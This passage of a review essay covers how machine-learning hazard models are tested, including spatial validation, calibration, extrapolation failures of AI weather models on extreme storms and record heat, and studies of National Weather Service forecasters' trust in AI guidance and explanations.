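In another test, they removed all training pixels within a chosen distance of each test pixel. The share of variance the model explained fell from 50% with no gap to about 15% at 50 km and almost nothing beyond 100 km. A random forest given only the pixels' coordinates did about as well at every distance. The 36 variables were also enough to locate a pixel to within about 25 km, so the original model could use them as coordinates, much as other models used the colours of paintings. A common diagnostic for spatial patterns in the model's errors detected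 no problem.

### How far away should the test sites be?

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue against spatial validation in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They recommend choosing test sites at random from the whole map and measuring what is there. Suppose surveyors have visited hillsides about 5 km apart across a whole province. Every other hillside is within a few kilometres of a visited one, so a test that removes all data within 100 km measures how well the model predicts at distances the map doesn't require. If the surveyors went to only two valleys, however, most of the province is far from any record, and a random split of those records will make the map look much more accurate than it is.

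Later simulations support both sides, according to the review *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026). Random cross-validation is often too optimistic, and spatial cross-validation is too pessimistic unless the samples are strongly clustered. The African inventories are strongly clustered, with large unsampled areas between them, so Ploton and colleagues' low scores are probably more accurate than the 53% for much of their map. The review measures the difficulty of prediction at each place on the map by its distance to the nearest training site, so a fair test should have a similar mix of distances between test and training sites. Random sampling of the whole map avoids the problem, but it requires fieldwork in roadless forest or on unstable slopes.

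For a warning system, the next case is also a new event, often in a new season. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, examined the main test in 137 studies that applied machine learning to hazards. The most common was a random split, used in 48 studies. Others held out whole events (31 studies), later periods (27), whole regions (25) or spatial blocks (seven), and some studies combined several of these. Practice is better than these figures suggest, because 98 of the studies included at least one test, main or secondary, on new events, places, times or sensors.

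### Places unlike the training data

A single test score can't describe a whole map, because some places resemble the training data and others don't. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the area of applicability, where the test score should hold on average. The method puts all features on a common scale and weights each by its importance to the model. For a new place k, it finds the most similar training record and calculates a dissimilarity index:

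DI_k = d_k / d̄

Here d_k is the distance to that record, measured in feature values rather than kilometres, and d̄ is the average distance between training records. The method also calculates the index for each training record, comparing it only with records from other parts of the cross-validation. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on mapping software, describes the usual cut-off, which is the 75th percentile of these values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

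Suppose the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. A new basin differs from its closest match by 0.6 in slope and 0.8 in rainfall, so the distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. If d̄ is 1.25, the index is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. This is above the cut-off, so the map should mark the basin as outside the area of applicability.

A place counts as familiar if it resembles just one training record, even an unusual one. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts how many training records lie within the cut-off distance. The index also weights features by importance scores, which can be wrong when features are correlated. More seriously, the index covers only the features in the model. The lateral-spreading model from Christchurch had no data on soil type, so a city with similar shaking and groundwater but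 different soil would count as familiar.

### Does 30% mean 30%?

Many hazard models output probabilities, and a person deciding whether to evacuate needs to know if those probabilities mean what they say. A model is calibrated if events that it forecasts at 30% happen 30% of the time. In this invented example, two flood models issue the same forecasts on 350 days:

| Forecast probability | Days | Floods, calibrated model | Floods, overconfident model |
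|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 (10%) | 32 (16%) |
| 30% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 28 (28%) |
| 70% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 25 (50%) |

Both models predict the right total of 85 floods, but when the overconfident one gives a 70% chance of a flood, the real chance is 50%. Anyone who has the past forecasts and a list of floods can discover this by comparing them, without examining how the model works.

Calibration alone isn't enough. A model that forecast a 24% chance of flooding every day would be calibrated here, since 85 floods in 350 days is 24%, but nobody could use it to decide when to evacuate. The opposite fault is also common. The two-parameter aftershock formula, for example, ranked locations well but gave probabilities that were far too high. Farajpoor and Narimani found explicitly calibrated probabilities in only two of their 137 studies.

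A model can also be well calibrated for ordinary weather but not for extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts for 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Temperatures in the hottest tenth of the local range occurred 14% more often than the probabilities forecast three days ahead implied, and record temperatures occurred 48% more often.

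### The largest flood a forest can predict

A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a flood bigger than the biggest one in those data.

Suppose a river's peak flow, in cubic metres per second, is always ten times the rainfall in millimetres, and the training storms go up to 50 mm. A decision tree might put the storms from 46 to 50 mm in its top group, with an average flow of 480. A 100 mm storm follows the same path through the tree as a 50 mm storm, so the tree predicts 480 for it too, although the real flow is 1,000.

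Averaging also pulls predictions near the ends of the range toward the middle. The random forest for central Africa overestimated low biomass and underestimated high biomass, which Ploton and colleagues call a common pattern with this method. Boosted trees level off too, because their splits also stop at the largest values in the data. A linear regression would extend its line beyond the data and, in this example, predict correctly, but it would be wrong if the river behaved differently once it overflowed its banks.

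A random split hides a model's failure on storms larger than those it was trained on, because the test storms come from the same range as the training storms. Holding out the largest storms for testing exposes this failure.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Neural networks have no such fixed ceiling, so researchers have to test how they behave beyond their training data. Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on versions of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. From one version, they removed every sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms with pressures below 970 hPa, which they treat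 as Category 5.

The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, and when a forecast started with an already strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken. All the networks had similar scores for global weather and for Category 1 and 2 storms, so the usual tests did not reveal the failure.

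When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the Western Pacific only, the networks still predicted that all the Category 5 storms there would intensify, though usually less accurately than networks trained on everything. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI weather models also drew on storms in other regions when forecasting the one that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Around the city, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, while the maximum for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm, but FuXi predicted less than 33 mm. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker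 ones.

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather from other places in a model's training data, so predicting it well doesn't show that the model could predict a storm stronger than any in that data, from anywhere on Earth.

There is some evidence that a learned model can reproduce storms more extreme than those it was trained on. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to generate rainstorms for southeast Texas, leaving out 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of each excluded storm. For a typical one, about a third of the model's versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. But the researchers had also told the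 model to produce an extreme storm, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance that a storm will be extreme.

### Record heat, scored again

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most systematic test until then of AI weather models on record-breaking weather. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on nearly 250,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES on average across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when records were broken by wider margins, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. The researchers concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected newer, probabilistic AI models to share it.

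Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. Wessel and colleagues point out that these AI models predict the average of the possible outcomes, because they are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The forecast that minimises squared error is 40°C, which is below the record and 2°C too low whenever the record is broken. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a perfect forecast of the average can fall further short as researchers select more extreme outcomes.

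Averaging doesn't fully explain HRES's lead. On the record days, a single run that predicts 38 or 42 at random is also 2°C too low on average, and its mean squared error is 8, compared with 4 for the averaged forecast. The choice of reference data seems to matter more for temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for two-day forecasts of heat and cold records from ERA5. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the forecasts were checked against ERA5, and larger errors when they were checked against the starting state of ECMWF's own forecasts. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

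A fairer test compares ensembles, which give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat over land in 2022:

| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
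| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The AI models had better Brier scores and calibration than either version of ECMWF's ensemble, although the ensemble missed far fewer records after a simple statistical correction.

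The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 contains about 623,000 local heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's starting states about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI models' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models were ahead again, with Brier scores for records 7–19% better, but half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI models' ensembles.

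Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, and all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records in ERA5. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on record heat two days ahead came from cases in which no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms, which is useful to a warning service, but it was hardly better when records were broken. For the most extreme cold, all four did better than ECMWF's ensemble on the events that occurred. Results for wind were mixed, and one small model did clearly worse than ECMWF's. The most extreme heat category had only 28 cases, many of them possibly from the same few heatwaves.

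For tropical cyclones, too, accuracy differs between parts of the forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. This may be fixable, since *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that an AI model trained partly on a database of past cyclones forecast intensity better than leading operational models.

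The new results overturn the claim that AI models generally fail on record heat, but they don't refute the cyclone experiment. This is because most local heat records probably resemble something in the global training data, and nobody has yet retrained one of the newer ensembles without strong cyclones.

### Faults that tests catch, and faults that they share

Testing the random forest model of African biomass at increasing distances from its training data showed that it was using its variables as proxies for location. Even an accurate list of the variables it relied on wouldn't have shown this. Explanations also don't show whether a forecast is well calibrated. SHAP can divide a forecast of 70% among rainfall, slope and soil, but the parts add up to 70% whether the real chance is 70% or 50%.

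Checking a model's physics wouldn't have exposed the failure on strong cyclones either. Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the balance between wind and pressure in FourCastNet's storms. Networks trained with and without strong cyclones got the balance near the centre wrong by similar amounts, but only those trained with them could forecast a Category 5 storm.

Testing can't reveal a fault that the test data share with the training data. If surveyors found landslides mainly near roads, a model that predicts landslides near roads will pass, because the sites held out for testing come from the same survey. Holding out a whole region doesn't help if surveyors worked from the roads there too. A geologist would at least be suspicious of a feature ranking with distance to the nearest road at the top. In Christchurch, test accuracy fell when engineers corrected the implausible curves, and only someone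 who looked at the curves could know they needed correcting.

When an explanation raises a suspicion about a model, a new test can often show whether the suspicion is correct. For the landslide model, the test is to compare its predictions with landslides mapped from satellite images, which cover remote hillsides as well as roadside ones.

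## What do forecasters and other experts need before they rely on a model?

The people who issue warnings decide for themselves what to rely on, so a model may pass every test and still go unused. At the US National Weather Service (NWS), forecasters consult many kinds of guidance as a storm approaches, including physics-based forecasts, statistical tools and a growing number of machine learning models. Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 of these forecasters online between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). The interviews usually lasted about an hour and a half. Each forecaster worked at a different office, and their median experience was 16 years.

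### How forecasters choose their tools

The forecasters described a recent storm that had been hard to predict and explained their choice of tools. They wanted to understand their guidance, but disagreed about what that requires. One had learned which models do best in which weather patterns. Another needed to know a model's strengths and limits, but not necessarily how its developers had derived it. A third would adopt a model at once if it performed well, without knowing what was in it. A fourth distrusted black boxes and believed a model only after understanding it and seeing it in action. Once this forecaster trusted a model, its workings mattered less, unless it was very sensitive to something like the moisture in the air.

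Forecasters gain much of their understanding of a model by using it. One forecaster had a favourite model whose weaknesses were consistent enough to adjust for. If a model always puts storms 50 km too far east, for example, a forecaster who has noticed this can move them back without knowing what causes the error.

Other people's results were less persuasive. The forecaster who distrusted black boxes also said that a model might have worked well where its developers studied it, but that this was no reason to believe it before trying it several times. This worry is sensible, since models often do worse far from their training data. But a few personal trials are weak evidence too. For example, a forecaster might watch five storms for which a model gives a 70% chance of hail, and three of them might produce it. That result has a probability of 31% whether the real chance is 70% or 50%. A forecaster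 would need many more storms to tell a calibrated model from an overconfident one, and severe hail is rare at any single office.

Forecasters also have limited time to learn about a model. They already have more tools than they can look at. Some test a new tool on a past storm to see whether it would have helped. One forecaster wanted to learn how a model derives its probabilities, but during training before the storm season rather than on the day of a severe event.

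### Sixteen forecasters rate two new products

Cains and colleagues then showed each forecaster one of two experimental products. Seven saw a random forest that predicts the probability of hail at least 2.5 cm across. Nine saw a convolutional network that sorts storms into supercells (long-lived rotating storms), organised lines of storms, and disorganised storms. Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead.

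After reading one introductory slide, the forecasters rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then read six notes about it, thinking aloud, and sorted them by whether each raised, lowered or did not affect the product's trustworthiness. Finally, they rated the product again.

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three forecasters, all of whom saw the hail product, declined to give one because they knew too little about it. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. The notes had these effects:

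| Information | Product | Raised | No effect | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (how past forecasts compared with what happened) | Both | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| The machine-learning technique | Both | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How developers trained the model | Both | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who the developers were | Both | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive maps of the output | Storm type | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The input variables | Hail | 5 | 2 | 0 |
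| Comparison with an existing official hail forecast | Hail | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Use of the network with a second weather model | Storm type | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The counts for training add up to only 14. The forecaster whose trust fell wanted a larger data set covering more years.

Forecasters reacted differently to the same facts about how the network was developed and used. Several were reassured that people had labelled the storm images used to train it, but others saw this as a source of uncertainty because experts often disagree about a storm's type. Reactions were most mixed when forecasters learned that the developers had trained the network on output from one physics-based weather model and then applied it to another. This made two forecasters more cautious, while others were impressed that the network still did well.

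Of the information shown to both groups, verification was the most widely welcomed, but some forecasters found it hard to use. Two said they had too little information to interpret the statistics. Another correctly noticed that the hail model did well with low-probability events, but wondered whether they had misread the results because guidance usually handles such events badly.

These counts are weak evidence about which information matters most. Nearly every note raised trust, and none described the product performing badly. No comparison group read something irrelevant, so some of the increase may come from spending an hour with a product and its friendly presenters. Cains and colleagues warn against using the counts as a checklist. Nobody used either product to make a forecast, so the ratings measure only perceived trustworthiness.

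The forecasters treated their ratings as provisional, and none gave a 10. One whose final rating was 8 still wouldn't trust the model completely, because machine learning can produce spurious results and the forecaster had seen only about two cases. Another gave it a 6 and wanted to compare its predictions with radar images of real storms. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops in three overlapping phases: a first introduction, further study outside working shifts, and repeated use in real weather.

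### Does it look like a real storm?

Many forecasters judged the products against their own conceptual model, a mental picture of how storms form and develop. One gave the storm-type product an 8 after the first slide because its predictions fitted this picture, but said a mismatch would not necessarily have meant the product was wrong. The interactive maps raised trust for all nine forecasters who saw them, partly because the forecasters could watch the predicted storms evolve and check whether the timing and locations made sense.

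Comparing a model's guidance with their own judgment is a quick way for forecasters to catch nonsense. But guidance that always agrees with the forecaster adds little. A model is most useful when it correctly predicts something the forecaster would have missed, and such a prediction may look wrong at first. Forecasters therefore need a way to distinguish these predictions from errors.

One forecaster described a case in which the product predicted a supercell behind the leading line of storms, where they would not have expected one. They wanted to know the model's inputs so that they could look at each one, such as the track of rotating updrafts, and find what had caused the prediction. Cains and colleagues see this as an opportunity for explainable AI. A local explanation could identify the responsible input directly, if it described the model accurately.

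### Where heatmaps stood on the list

Before the interviews, the same forecasters had rated 20 kinds of information about guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. They rated each one twice, once for learning about a new tool and once for using it on shift. At least half of them rated these essential:

| Stage | Information or ability |
|---|---|
| Both | Comparing the guidance with observations; knowing how it fails; knowing how it verifies, alone and against other guidance; interacting with it; seeing the inputs behind an output; knowing the input variables |
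| Learning only | Knowing why it works or fails; knowing how the output is derived; knowing the training data; examining past cases |
| On shift only | Comparing it with similar guidance for the same time; seeing how it changes from one run to the next |

Cains and colleagues report that 13 of the 20 items were essential to at least half the forecasters. Those 13 do not include knowing which information was most important to the model's output, for example through input rankings or heatmaps, or knowing how the model weights each input. Fewer than eight forecasters therefore considered each of these explanations essential, though others may have found them useful.

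The list includes seeing the inputs behind an output, which doesn't require feature attribution. A forecaster can look up the shear and moisture at a point on the map. This shows what went into the model but not how much each input contributed, so the forecaster has to judge whether the prediction follows from them.

A forecaster who asks why guidance works or fails also wants an explanation, but a heatmap of one prediction wouldn't provide it. It would be more useful to explain that a hail model does poorly when storms merge, and to give several past examples and a physical reason. Developers could prepare this kind of explanation before the season by analyzing many failures.

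Forecasters also seemed to distinguish between information that raised their trust and information they needed. Learning about the technique raised trust for 13 of the 16, and learning about the developers did so for 11, but neither is on the essential list. A developer who wants better ratings might therefore present different information from one who wants to help forecasters find errors.

The interviews can't show how forecasters react to a heatmap, because none of the six notes was about feature attribution. *NWS Forecaster Perceptions of New AI Guidance for Coastal Fog Prediction* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) reports on related interviews that did include feature attribution, for a network that predicts coastal fog. One forecaster in those interviews said that looking at the ingredients and what the AI was picking up on could increase trust, and that verification alone was not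 enough. But a forecaster who sees only one explanation can't know whether grouping the grid cells differently would have given the opposite picture, as it could for the fog network FogNet.

### What "explainable" means in a forecast office

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, asked more than 25 NWS forecasters what "trustworthy", "explainable" and "interpretable" meant to them. In the preliminary results, forecasters thought mostly about their own work, including their personal experience with a product, its user interface, and whether it would have a role in their communication with colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters. The research literature focused instead on performance, technical understanding and particular methods.

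A forecaster who calls guidance explainable may mean that they could explain it to someone else. Suppose a model raises the chance of hail over a county from 10% to 40%. An emergency manager who asks why needs an answer about the storm, such as stronger updrafts arriving earlier than expected. A SHAP plot might help the forecaster find that answer, but a meteorologist would still have to connect the scores to the weather. A plot that describes the model less accurately could also help the forecaster tell a convincing story, so the fact that an explanation is easy to communicate is not evidence that it is faithful to the model.

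### The label and the fear of replacement

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, combined the 16 storm interviews with 13 about coastal fog, which took place between December 2022 and July 2023. They asked all 29 forecasters about AI in general. Only one preferred the term "artificial intelligence" to "machine learning". Some associated "artificial intelligence" with films in which AI goes wrong, while "machine learning" sounded like an extension of statistical methods they already used.

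To find out whether the label affects judgement, the researchers called the products AI or machine learning in 17 interviews and "new guidance" in the other 12. At the end, they told these 12 forecasters that the product was a form of AI. None said this would make them think worse of it. Several didn't care, as long as it verified well and helped with their work. One said it became especially important to know where and on what data the developers had trained it. Another said they would probably assume that a machine-learning product was better, but admitted that this "probably wouldn't be the right way to think about it". Cains and colleagues also found no meaningful differences between the 16 storm forecasters' assessments of the labelled and unlabelled versions.

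No forecaster opposed using AI, although Wirz and colleagues point out that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of the researchers. Some were enthusiastic and others had reservations. A prominent fear was that AI would replace forecasters or remove them from the process. Some felt this themselves and others had heard it from colleagues. Even so, the forecasters said they would use whatever helped them protect life and property, and several expected to spend more time advising emergency managers and less studying model output.

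Forecasters also had technical worries. They feared that models would miss rare extremes, that colleagues would rely on them in conditions outside their training data, and that predictions would change erratically from one run to the next. Some thought the models might be too much of a black box to use with confidence. One forecaster, who knew something about how the models work, worried that people could come to trust a tool in ordinary weather and that it would then fail in an extreme event because no laws of physics constrained it. This is roughly what happened when researchers trained an AI weather model without strong cyclones, though later AI models did better on record heat than the forecaster's worry implies.

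Some of the forecasters' expectations were less realistic. Developers usually train a machine-learning model once and retrain it only occasionally, but several forecasters believed that a model continually learns from its own forecasts and corrects itself. A forecaster who excuses an error for this reason may see the same error again the following week. Another forecaster valued AI because they thought it was free of human bias, even though people had labelled the training images for the storm-type network.

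These opinions are also dated, because forecasters' views changed considerably between 2021 and 2023 and have probably changed again since. None of the forecasters who saw the unlabelled version early in the study realised that the product was AI, but many of the later ones did. Later interviewees also had more hands-on experience, named AI weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and had more reservations.

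### Do forecasters judge machine learning differently?

*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) found few differences between how participants evaluated machine-learning products and other guidance. The paper reports a survey at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed, an annual event where forecasters and researchers try out experimental tools. Researchers had previously noticed, mostly from anecdotes, that forecasters seemed slow to accept machine learning, and often blamed the models' complexity and opacity.

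This makes sense if forecasters already know physics-based models mainly by their behaviour, as the interviews suggest. But opacity could still be a problem. Forecasters might object equally to any guidance whose failures they can't understand, and Harrison and colleagues stress the need for thorough training and products whose behaviour can be explained. People who attend a testbed may also be more open to new tools than colleagues who don't.

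The survey found larger differences between groups of respondents than between types of model. Operational forecasters, researchers and academics disagreed notably about which factors matter most for a new product's success in operations. A developer who asks other researchers what forecasters need may therefore get the wrong answer.

### When does an explanation improve judgement?

An explanation can make a forecaster more confident without making the forecast any better. It improves judgement most if it helps the forecaster tell when the model is wrong. In this invented example, a model answers yes or no to whether each of 100 storms will produce hail, and is right about 80 of them. The forecaster either follows the model or gives the opposite answer:

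| | Follows the model when it is right (80 storms) | Follows the model when it is wrong (20 storms) | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Explanation that reveals errors | 72 | 4 | 88 |

With the persuasive explanation, the forecaster over-relies on the model, following it 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy still rises from 70 to 77 because this model is more accurate than the forecaster working with no explanation. Persuasion alone cannot raise accuracy above the model's 80. If the model were right about only 60 storms, the same persuasion would lower the forecaster's score from 65 to 59.

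Researchers who measured only trust would rank the persuasive explanation first, because the forecaster follows the model for 95 storms rather than 76. Even if they measured accuracy, they could miss the difference without a condition that revealed errors. To find out what an explanation does, they need to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

### An experiment with real storms

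*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment at the same testbed in May and early June 2022. Participants predicted where tornadoes, large hail and damaging winds would occur during each of two one-hour periods later that afternoon. Everyone could use an experimental physics-based system that produces an ensemble of 18 forecasts. One group also had machine-learning guidance, which used this system's output to estimate the probability that each storm would produce each hazard. Participants were randomly assigned to groups and switched groups during the week. Each group contained two NWS forecasters and four to six other participants, many of them researchers.

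The guidance came with explanation graphics. When a participant clicked on a storm, a panel showed where the storm's values for five features fell among those of past storms that had produced the hazard. The researchers had chosen these features, which were the same for every storm, by combining several importance rankings with their own expertise.

This panel is much simpler than a SHAP explanation. It shows, for example, that tonight's updraft is stronger than in most past hailstorms, but not how much the updraft contributed to the model's 40%. If the prediction depended mainly on a sixth feature, the panel would not show it. But the comparison with past storms is easy to check and close to how forecasters already think.

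The NWS forecasters predicted all three hazards better with the machine-learning guidance. On a score that rises with detected events and falls with false alarms, they did 20–25% better for hail and wind and over 50% better for tornadoes, though there were only 70 tornado reports. Their probabilities were also better calibrated. Participants gave significantly higher ratings, on a five-point scale, to the previous day's forecasts that NWS forecasters had made with the guidance. The other participants, who had only two or three days' exposure to the guidance, did about as well as or better than NWS forecasters who didn't have it.

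On 3 May, the guidance highlighted northwest Ohio, where the physics-based system showed only a weak sign of damaging wind. The forecasters with the guidance included the area, and damaging winds occurred there. The NWS forecasters without it greatly underestimated the event. On 26 May, the guidance seems to have helped one forecaster draw a small area that matched the wind reports well. The forecasters without it warned of an area six times larger on average. When the group with the guidance did poorly, the other group did too, which is some evidence that the guidance did not often make forecasts much worse.

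### Better forecasts without more confidence

The two groups were about equally confident in their forecasts, and the small differences were not statistically significant. But most participants who had the guidance said it had increased their confidence. People's reports of what affected them can therefore differ from what a comparison between groups shows, which is another reason to be cautious about the notes that forecasters sorted in the interviews.

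Participants with the guidance reported looking at more products from the physics-based system, often 11 or more, while those without it often looked at ten or fewer. Flora and colleagues had expected the guidance to save time, because it condenses many weather variables into one probability. A forecaster interviewed by Cains and colleagues had hoped for the same, reasoning that someone who knows which variables a model uses needn't check them all separately. The participants with the guidance may have been checking surprising predictions, such as the one for Ohio, and this extra checking might also explain part of their better performance.

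Most participants found the explanation graphics at least somewhat useful, though slightly less so than the guidance itself. Some said the graphics helped them understand the model's inputs, which made them more confident in their forecasts. Others barely used them, didn't know how to change a forecast in response, or felt overloaded with information. The researchers also showed participants one example graphic with features chosen for the individual storm and one with the same five features used for every storm, and more participants preferred the storm-specific version. One suggested that the choice should depend on the situation, with storm-specific features for regions where strong winds are unusual.

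The experiment can't show whether the explanations improved the forecasts, because one group received both the guidance and the graphics and the other received neither. A third group, with the guidance but no graphics, would have separated the two effects. The control group could also have opened the guidance, since only an honour system and frequent reminders from facilitators discouraged it. The participants were volunteers keen on new tools, and Flora and colleagues acknowledge that some may have trusted the guidance too much.

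Studying explanations can also worsen people's performance by adding to their mental workload, according to research outside weather forecasting by Gunning and colleagues (2021), cited by Flora and colleagues. The explanations were reliably helpful only when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Those are the cases that matter in the invented hail example, but the finding suggests that showing an explanation for every storm wastes attention. A display could instead offer an explanation on request, or draw attention to it when a storm is unlike those in the training data.

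Expertise probably matters as well. Flora and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 in which novices were more likely to trust AI too much, and more advanced users gained more from explanations. An experienced forecaster who sees that a hail prediction depends on an implausible updraft can reject it, while a novice may notice only that the prediction came with an explanation. Results from one group therefore may not apply to the other, and flood engineers or fire managers may differ from both.

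### A benefit asserted but not tested

In many papers, researchers claim that explanations help decision-makers but don't ask any decision-makers whether they do. In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained five models to predict wildfires and used SHAP to explain the models' predictions. They used 25,722 records from the Mediterranean, each covering 30 days of weather and other conditions, and 1,248 shorter records from California. The most accurate model was a Transformer, a deep network that compares all the days in a record with each other. It was right 87.5% of the time in the Mediterranean and 78.7% in California, compared with 77.2% and 76.3% for a random forest.

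Temperature had the greatest influence on all the models. Vu and colleagues argue that such results agree with what scientists know about fire and therefore increase trust in the predictions. They also say that their analysis helps experts and response teams make decisions, and that their maps and charts make the results more accessible to emergency planners. But no planner or firefighter took part in the study. It shows that the models' explanations look plausible, but it does not show that anyone understands them, trusts the models more or makes better decisions.

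The practical advice also goes beyond the results. Because a few features had high SHAP values nearly four weeks before a fire, Vu and colleagues suggest that these early signals could trigger evacuation planning or firefighter deployment. But a high SHAP value shows only that the model used the early data in a prediction that also drew on the following weeks. An agency acting on day 4 would have none of that later data. Researchers would have to give a model only the first four days of data and measure its accuracy to find out whether the agency could rely on the early signal.

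A second result shows that a feature ranking can be a poor guide to which measurements an agency needs. When the researchers trained the Transformer on only the ten features with the highest SHAP values, it was right 83.9% of the time. With only the ten lowest-ranked features, it was still right 80.1% of the time. Like neighbouring rain gauges, the two sets of features evidently contained much of the same information, even though the full model hardly used the lower-ranked set.

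The choice of cases is a more serious problem for emergency use. Vu and colleagues applied SHAP only to fires that the model had predicted correctly, to make the results consistent and reliable. The SHAP charts therefore leave out every missed fire and every false alarm, so a fire manager can't learn from them what the model's mistakes look like. Knowing how guidance fails was among the things NWS forecasters most often called essential, and Gunning and colleagues found explanations most helpful when the AI was wrong.

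## Has opacity slowed the use of learned models in high-stakes decisions?

Many researchers believe agencies hold back from learned models because nobody can follow how the models reach their answers. Weather researchers raised this problem at a 2019 workshop in Oxford. *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate*, which came out of that workshop, adds that people often complain of a "black box" without knowing much about the field. *Image processing and AI techniques for climate change detection using remote sensing*, a 2026 review, still warns that limited transparency can slow acceptance of AI-made maps and complicate their use in regulation and in court.

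Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience* that explanation methods should increase trust and adoption by restoring some of the understanding people may lose as models become more complex. They believe that when a natural hazard threatens, people may not trust a model they don't understand, and that this can keep an agency from using it.

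The paper makes four recommendations, summarised by Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German institute where several of its authors work. Stakeholders and users should demand explainable models. Researchers need teaching material that covers what each method can explain and where it fails. Geoscientists and AI experts should form international partnerships. Standard workflows should make explanation a routine part of hazard modelling.

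The argument can fail at several points. An explanation may not help anyone understand the model, or people may understand it and trust it no more than before. An agency that does trust a model may still lack the data, money or legal authority to use it.

### Counting explanations

Dramsch and colleagues searched 2.3 million preprint abstracts from 2007 to 2022. AI appeared in 25.5% of the papers and explainable AI in 6.1%, according to ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box*. If both are percentages of all the papers, about one AI paper in four mentioned explainable AI. The team also surveyed researchers who had contributed hazard projects to a United Nations working group. Those who used explanation methods wanted to build trust, learn from their data or improve their models. Non-users cited the effort, time and resources required.

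This evidence is about why researchers don't explain their models, which is a separate question from why agencies don't use them. One finding even suggests that opacity does not often deter users. ECMWF reports that developers in natural hazards and surveying prioritize explainability only when paying users or funders require it. If developers regularly lost users because of opacity, they would have a good reason to explain their models without being told to. However, many of them may never get as far as dealing with a user.

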